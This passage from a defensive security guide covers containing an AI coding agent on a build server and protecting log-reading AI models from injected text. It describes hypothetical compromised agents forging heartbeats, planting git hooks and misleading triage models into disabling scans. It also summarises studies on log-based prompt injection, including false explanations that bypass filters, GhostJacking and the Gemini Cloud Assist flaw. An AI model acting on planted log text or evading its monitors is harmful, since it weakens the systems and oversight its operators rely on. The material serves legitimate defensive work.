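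OpenClaw has also mishandled links. GitLab's *GHSA-qcc4-p59m-p54m* (2026) describes how OpenClaw's sandbox could treat a path as inside the workspace when a link led outside. GitLab's *GHSA-6f72-9gxx-98mj* (2026), withdrawn as a duplicate, refers to a link swapped during a write.

Such checks are hard to get right, so the build server should avoid needing them. The host prepares the working copy before the agent starts and writes later messages only to the status directory, which the agent can't change. The host still has to read one file the agent produces, the finished build archive. The program that collects the archive should accept only an ordinary file, open it without following links, and copy it to a directory outside the agent's reach. The scanner then examines that copy, so the agent can't replace the file after the scan.

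An administrator can test this by replacing the archive with a link to a harmless host file. The host should refuse the link and log the attempt. The same log entry is a warning sign in normal operation, because a legitimate build doesn't need to replace its archive with a link to a path outside the working copy.

### What a false heartbeat can and can't do

A *heartbeat* is a regular signal that a program is still working. NanoClaw's runtime updates a file called `.heartbeat` whenever the model's provider sends an event, and the host uses the file's age to find containers that are stuck. NanoClaw documents two limits:

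| The host kills the container if it sees no heartbeat | Default | Range an administrator can set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For a long time | 30 minutes | 1 minute to 24 hours |
| After the container has claimed a message | 60 seconds | 10 seconds to 24 hours |

Both limits increase if the agent declares that a command will take longer. NanoClaw doesn't limit total running time, to avoid killing long but legitimate work.

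The heartbeat file is in NanoClaw's writable session folder, so any process in the container can update it. A hostile process could use this to keep its container running indefinitely, even if the declared command time were capped. The message the container had claimed would stay unanswered, because the host retries a message only after the container has stopped. The agent would also have more time to misuse the access it already has.

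A false heartbeat gives the agent no new access, however. The proxy's rules and the approval requirements stay the same. The agent also can't make a stopped container appear to be running, because NanoClaw's host uses separate runtime events to track whether a container is running. If an administrator deletes the session, the host stops its container within about a minute, whatever the heartbeat shows.

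If the agent withholds its heartbeat, the host kills the container and retries the message in a new one. After five failed tries, it gives up. Withholding the heartbeat gains an attacker little, since the agent could have ignored the message anyway.

File dates are also unreliable, because a program can set its own file's date in the future. microsandbox, another sandbox runtime, uses a sequence number instead, and the host uses its own clock to record when the number last increased. A hostile process can still keep raising the number, but it can't appear active for hours by setting one false date.

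For the build server, the host should use heartbeats only to end tasks early. It could give each task two hours by its own clock and stop the task sooner if the heartbeat indicates that it is stuck. An administrator can test this by running a program that updates the heartbeat forever and checking that the host still stops the container after two hours. If a task keeps sending heartbeats but makes no requests to the model for a long time, something is probably wrong with it.

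### Workspace files that run on the host

The agent's most important output is code, and developers' tools run some project files automatically. Docker lists several kinds that an agent with write access to a project can change:

| File | When it can run |
| --- | --- |
| Git hooks, which are scripts attached to Git actions | When someone commits or pushes |
| Automated build settings | When someone pushes the branch |
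| Build files | When someone builds or installs the project |
| Editor settings | When someone opens the project |
| Settings for AI coding tools | When someone starts the tool |

These files are harmless while they stay in the sandbox, but on the host they run with the privileges of whoever opens or builds the project. Docker advises users to treat files changed in a sandbox like a pull request from an untrusted contributor and review them before trusting them on the host.

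An ordinary code review misses Git hooks because Git keeps them in the `.git` directory, which doesn't appear in a diff. A reviewer has to check that directory separately. An unexpected new hook is a strong sign of an attack.

Docker's clone mode removes this part of the problem, because the agent can't write to the user's repository and the user only fetches commits from the agent's private copy. A commit can't carry hooks or the repository's Git settings, so the agent can't plant either on the host. Build files and editor settings are normally part of the project, so they still arrive with the branch and can run as soon as someone checks it out and builds it or opens it in an editor. Review is therefore still necessary, but clone mode limits it to the visible changes.

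The code host tool on the build server should not run Git in the agent's working copy, because hooks and settings there can make Git start other programs. Those programs would have the tool's privileges and possibly its access token. The tool should keep its own repository outside the sandbox and receive the agent's commits as data, much as in clone mode. To check this, an administrator can add a hook to the agent's copy that creates an empty marker file, push a branch through the tool, and confirm that no marker appears on the host.

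Reviewers should read the changes in the agent's pull requests on the code host's website before opening the branch in an editor. The company already holds automated builds until that review is complete.

### The log path for the build server

The container's output reaches the central store in six steps:

1. A small program on the host, the *reader*, receives everything the container prints. It has no way to send anything back.
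2. The reader removes known secrets and then divides the output into records, at each line break or when a record reaches 4 KiB. In the opposite order, a secret could escape removal because half of it was in the next record.
3. It puts the agent's text into a single JSON field and adds its own labels in other fields. They give the task, the container, the host's time, a running number and the words "self-reported".
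4. It appends the record to a file that it can't shorten or rewrite.
5. The log shipper, which runs under an ordinary account, sends the file to the central store with a credential that can only add records.
6. A separate parser extracts details such as test results. It has no network connection or secrets, and it runs under an account that can do almost nothing else.

The proxy and the code host tool write their own files in the same format, with the label "host-recorded".

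The labels prevent forgery only if the agent can't supply them. The reader must therefore treat the agent's output as plain text even if it looks like JSON, because merging its fields with the labels could let the agent replace a label. The logging service on many Linux systems follows a similar rule. According to *systemd.journal-fields(7)*, a Linux manual page, the service adds the fields that begin with an underscore, and the program that sends the message can't alter them. The page also warns that for ordinary printed output, these fields may describe the parent process that opened the connection. So if each container has its own stream, a label can reliably identify the container, but it may not identify the program inside.

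The parser is the part most likely to contain a flaw, because it interprets the agent's text in detail. An attacker who takes it over can falsify the test results, but the agent could already do that. The parser should read from a copy of the log so that a crash doesn't interrupt collection.

The size limits should come from measurements of ordinary builds. Suppose a noisy build on the server prints about 5 MiB in total, with short bursts of 200 lines a second, and that the server runs one task at a time:

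| Source | Limit | Maximum per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Container output, with only a rate limit | 200 records per second × 4 KiB × 86,400 seconds | 67,500 MiB |
| Container output, with an allowance per task | 50 MiB × 40 tasks | 2,000 MiB |
| Proxy and code host tool together | 10 records per second × 1 KiB × 86,400 seconds | 844 MiB |

A rate limit that suits a normal build would still let the agent write about 66 GiB a day, so the server needs the allowance as well. With both, the daily maximum is 2,844 MiB (about 2.8 GiB), and 40 GiB of disk holds two weeks of logs. The company should divide that space into separate areas for the container's output and the host-recorded events.

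Anyone can file a bug report, so without the limit of 40 tasks an attacker could start as many as they liked. The 4 KiB limit must apply to the finished record, including its labels, because a control character takes up one byte in the output but six in JSON, and even an empty line produces a full set of labels.

An administrator can check each part from a test container or the relevant account:

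| Part | Test | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Append-only transfer | Use the reader's account to shorten the file, and the log shipper's credential to delete a stored record | Both attempts fail |
| Structured encoding | Request a web address that contains an encoded line break and a colour code | The proxy's log gains one record, with both characters visible as text |
| Source labels | Print a line that imitates a host-recorded event, with false labels | The store keeps the line as text, under the true labels |
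| Size and rate limits | Print full-length lines without stopping | The output slows to 800 KiB a second, and the host freezes the container after about 64 seconds |
| Unprivileged parser | Give the parser a damaged file, then use its account to open a secret and an outside connection | Parsing may fail, collection continues, and both attempts to get access fail |

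## When a language model reads the monitoring data

An agent can mislead a language model with ordinary words in a log, whereas it needs a flaw or a special character to attack a parser or a terminal that way. Many companies now use language models to summarise alerts, look for the cause of a fault, and propose or carry out a repair, a practice known as *AIOps* (AI for IT operations). Log text that once went unread can then influence decisions about the system that produced it.

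Outsiders can put text into a log they have no access to. Programs often record an error together with the input that caused it, so staff can find out what went wrong. If somebody on a social network tries to follow a user who doesn't exist, the log may include the name they typed, which can be a whole sentence. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore describes telemetry as a channel an adversary can write to. A model that later investigates the error may mistake the typed sentence for a diagnosis.

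### Commands and false explanations

A false explanation planted in a log is harder to recognise than an injected command to abandon the task, because it appears to give the model the cause and repair it was asked to find. It might blame the errors on an incompatible database and recommend an older version with a known security flaw. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls this technique *adversarial reward-hacking*, because the attacker offers the model a shortcut to its goal.

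Correct log formatting doesn't stop either kind of text. Encoding and source labels prevent an outsider from forging a separate entry, but here the entry records a real error, and the outsider's words are in the correct field. A language model reads the words in that field, which a parser would handle as a value.

The format of a log can help an attacker get instructions past a filter. Shah (2026) ran injected text through commercial filters for *LogJack*, a test of models that debug cloud systems. Microsoft's filter flagged 1 of 32 texts inside log entries and Google's flagged none, although both recognised the same texts without the surrounding log entry. Shah thinks the filters missed them because timestamps and service names make an instruction look like normal operations.

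### The attack on three test applications

In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Pasquini and colleagues consider an attacker who can use an application's public website but has no account on its servers and doesn't know which model the company uses. The attacker sends many faulty requests that contain a false explanation, and the resulting errors trigger an alert. An AI agent then investigates, reads the explanation in the logs and proposes the attacker's repair, which weakens the system.

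The researchers tried this on a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system, all from a public benchmark. On each, they tested two agent designs with two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs: adding a malicious package source, downgrading a service to a vulnerable version, and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials. An attack counted as successful if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. Another model made this comparison, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 cases they checked by hand.

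| Test | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- |
| All 180 trials | 90% |
| Social network only | 97% |
| Hotel booking system only | 82% |
| The more elaborate agent design with GPT-4.1 | 82% |
| The same agent on a fixed schedule, with no alert to start it | 11 of 15 |
| Ordinary injected commands instead of false explanations | None |

The researchers tried the ordinary commands on the combination that had seemed easiest to attack. The agent recognised a malicious request in just over half of these runs and usually ignored the text in the other runs. So these models had largely learned to reject commands, but this didn't help them reject a wrong diagnosis.

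In the hotel system, an outsider's text could appear only in recorded web addresses, where encoding replaces spaces and punctuation with codes. In some runs, this garbled the explanation enough that the agent ignored it, but most attacks still worked.

Pasquini and colleagues also tested three prompt-injection filters. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed every false explanation, and DataSentinel, a research system, missed 85%. None raised a false alarm on clean data. The filters look for signs of an attempt to take over the model, and a false explanation contains few of them.

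### How AIOpsShield removes outside text

The same researchers built a defence, AIOpsShield, that doesn't try to judge whether text is malicious. It uses the regular structure of telemetry to find the fields that outsiders can influence, and replaces their contents. The company prepares it before the agent goes into service:

1. A program explores the application and lists the places that accept input. Staff can add any that it missed.
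2. A second program sends requests with a unique marker in every field it can change.
3. AIOpsShield searches all logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including encoded forms of it. Any field that contains the marker is one that an outsider can write to.
4. For each kind of entry with such a field, it creates a template that separates the fixed parts from the variable ones. A language model writes the templates for loosely structured entries, and the program tests them on sample entries and asks for corrections if they fail.

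While the agent is working, AIOpsShield checks each piece of telemetry before the agent receives it:

5. It compares the entry with the templates and picks out the untrusted fields.
6. It replaces each untrusted value with a label, such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused fifty errors.
7. It passes the cleaned entry to the agent and leaves the original in the store for staff.

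The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded.

They also measured whether the missing text made normal diagnosis harder. An agent using GPT-4.1 attempted 12 tasks three times each under both conditions, and succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. The difference could easily be chance, but the test was small and covered only two kinds of fault, and the agent never solved five of the tasks under either condition. A fault that occurs only with a particular input would probably be harder to diagnose if the agent couldn't see that input.

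The result against attacks is also limited because the researchers repeated the original attacks and didn't design new ones to get around the templates. AIOpsShield can miss an input that nobody found during preparation, and its templates can't match an entry that has no regular structure. A company would have to repeat the preparation when an update changes what the application logs. The defence covers only telemetry, so a malicious tool could still mislead the agent.

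### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 date from 2024 and 2025, and later models resist planted text better, though not reliably. In April 2026, Shah tested eight models on 32 log entries and other cloud records containing planted text, five times each. Each model acted as an agent that was supposed to investigate faults and could run commands to fix them. Llama 3.3 70B ran the attacker's exact command in 86.2% of trials, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

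Although Sonnet scored zero, in 19.4% of trials it ran some other command that the test classed as dangerous. In August, the security company Tenet demonstrated an attack it calls GhostJacking, which worked in 9 of 10 attempts against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the same model. The demonstration began with a web request that a firewall had correctly blocked. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the firewall's log kept the request's text word for word, and an agent reviewing the event followed the instructions in it and redirected the company's internet domain to the attacker.

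The most important difference between the two tests is probably that Shah used a fixed set of texts, whereas Tenet had another AI agent reword its attack after each refusal until the target accepted it.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested both kinds of attacker in a simulated company. The models had to decide whether security alerts were harmless and could be closed. Fixed commands in the logs caused Gemini 3.1 flash-lite to close one attack wrongly and Gemini 4 none. An attacker that saw each verdict and tried again got flash-lite to close 56% of the attacks that the model had previously kept open, within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 17% after the first attempt and no more within four. The successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that a team had authorised a debugging program for an urgent repair. The models had instructions to treat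 every field as untrusted data, but a cover story can mislead a model that still treats it as data.

Canale also found that triage models can dismiss real attacks even when no one has planted text to mislead them. When Gemini 4 judged every alert, 12 of 39 detected attacks had no open alert left. A company that worries only about injection could overlook this larger source of error.

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* that attacks on three commercial models without special defences succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Attacks still succeeded 76.4% of the time when the researchers split the attack text across several log entries, which defeats a filter that checks entries one by one. Combining input filtering, a stronger prompt and output checks reduced successful attacks by about 90%.

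### A planted link in Google's log summaries

Google had to fix a flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist, an assistant that explains logs to its cloud customers. The assistant read raw log entries, including the User-Agent header, where a web browser identifies itself but which any sender can change. Researchers at the security company Tenable sent a test service a request with an instruction in that header. When they asked Gemini to explain the log entry, acting as the customer, its summary contained a link to a fake login page. Tenable's *The Trifecta* notes that the interface hid the planted text unless the user expanded the details.

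The attacker needed only a service that accepted public requests, not an account with the customer. Tenable also thought an attacker could have made the assistant query the customer's cloud resources, which it had permission to do, and put the results into a link.

Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024, and Google said on 5 March 2025 that it had been fixed. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), log summaries no longer display clickable links. This blocks the easiest way to exploit a manipulated summary but doesn't by itself stop planted text from making the summary wrong.

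### What each defence leaves open

Removing outside text is the strongest defence when possible, because text the model never receives can't mislead it. This works best for telemetry with fixed fields. Marking the text as untrusted is much weaker. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this on GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. One of their attacks added a fake end-of-log marker followed by a verdict that the activity was harmless. It spoiled 96% of the model's summaries with no defence, and 75% with field tags and a warning. The same attack changed only 17% of the model's simple labels, so a model that picks from a few codes is safer than one that writes a free summary.

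Restricting what the model can do limits the damage when it is misled by a false explanation. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes an assistant for power grid operators that can use only listed tools and needs approval for any action with side effects. In 70 attack runs, it never took an unauthorised action. The remaining risk was that it would misread the data and mislead its operators.

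Permission to close alerts can quietly restore an agent's power to act, since a closed alert can hide an attack as effectively as a changed firewall rule. A second agent that acts on the first one's findings can also restore that power. In another part of Tenet's demonstration, described in SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, an analysis agent read a planted error report and presented the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent trusted that conclusion and ran the attacker's program.

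Evidence from a second source can expose a false explanation if the attacker can't write to that source too. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which a model must search a log system for evidence before deciding on an alert. The search helps only if it finds independent records, since ten entries from one attacker are no better than one. In a test of Canale's complete system, the attacker twice got Gemini 4 to close an alert, but staff would still have noticed both attacks because each had set off another alert that the attacker couldn't influence.

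Human approval adds little protection when the false explanation is convincing. The attacker can choose a repair that looks routine, and the agent may strengthen the case for it. Pasquini and colleagues saw agents look up true details, such as the exact version of the web server, and add them to the attacker's diagnosis. They didn't test human reviewers, but an administrator who checks that version number will find it correct and may then trust the rest. People already approve most of the requests they see, and they have less reason to refuse one backed by accurate details.

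Approval works better if the reviewer sees the proposed change and the host-recorded events, and asks what else the change would allow, before reading the model's explanation. The reviewer should be suspicious of a downgrade or a new package source, whatever the stated reason. The reviewer should also know which part of the diagnosis came from text that an outsider could write.

### A triage model for the build server

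Suppose the invented company wants a model to sort the build server's alerts. The coding agent could mislead this model more easily than a website's visitors could, because it can print any text and choose file names and commands. For example, a compromised agent could print a message saying that the scanner often rejects this library by mistake and that staff should exclude its directory. If the triage model repeated this as advice, an administrator might turn off the scan that had caught the agent.

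AIOpsShield's templates wouldn't help much with a build log, which has no fixed structure. The company should instead keep the container's output away from the triage model and build each alert from host-recorded events. Those events also contain text that the agent chose, so a small program has to replace it first:

| Information about an alert | Who determines it | What the triage model receives |
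| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of alert, task number, time | The host | The value |
| Scan result | The host | The verdict and a rule code |
| Number of refused requests, amount of data sent | The host measures it, but the agent can influence it | The number |
| Destination of a refused request | The agent | The name if it is on a list the company wrote in advance, otherwise a label such as "unknown destination 3" |
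| Web paths, branch names, file names, command lines | The agent | A label, which stays the same if the value recurs |
| Container output, commit messages, the bug report | The agent or a stranger | Nothing |

The agent can still influence the numbers, for instance by sending its data in smaller amounts, but it can't add an explanation for them. The filtering also prevents the model's provider from receiving secrets that appear in command lines or output.

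The triage model should run outside the coding agent's container, with no shell and no connection to the host's services. It returns codes and the numbers of the records that support them, and staff open those records in the safe log viewer. A separate program carries out the few actions it may request:

| Action | Allowed? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank alerts and group those from one task | Yes | Staff still see all of them |
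| Request more host-recorded events about the task | Yes, from a list of fixed queries | The results go through the same filter |
| Freeze the task's container | Yes | A mistake only delays a pull request |
| Close an alert | No | A mistake could hide an attack |
| Resume a frozen container | No | A person has to check what happened first |
| Change the firewall, the scanner, the egress allowlist or installed software | No | An attacker would want exactly these changes |

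The fixed rules that stop the agent or wake somebody at night have to work without the triage model, so that a deceived model can trigger an extra freeze but never prevent one. Automatic freezing shouldn't replace human review. In Canale's simulation, automatic action on the model's verdicts contained 17 attacks, typically within 9 minutes. People who reviewed every alert took about 29 minutes but contained 32 attacks.

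With at most 40 tasks a day, staff can look at every group of alerts, so the model doesn't need permission to close any. The company might not need a model, because fixed rules can do much of the sorting. A larger company may have too many alerts for staff to review every group. It could follow Canale's design, in which a fixed policy sends the riskiest alerts to people before the model sees them. In the first three simulated periods, 102 of 127 detected attacks reached people this way, and Gemini 4 hid none of the other 25. In three further periods, Gemini 4 hid four attacks, so this design still needs regular checks of closed alerts.

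Developers may also want a model to explain failed builds, which requires reading the container's output. The company can use a separate model without tools for this and show its answers only to developers. If the triage model received those answers, the agent's text would reach it through them.

An administrator can test the filter with the method AIOpsShield uses to find untrusted fields. A test task puts a unique marker into a file name, a branch name, a web path, a command and its printed output, and then triggers an alert. The marker should appear in the original records but nowhere in the triage model's prompts. A second test should simulate attacks whose numbers look harmless, adjust the attacks after each verdict, and count how many the model ranks too low for staff to reach in time.
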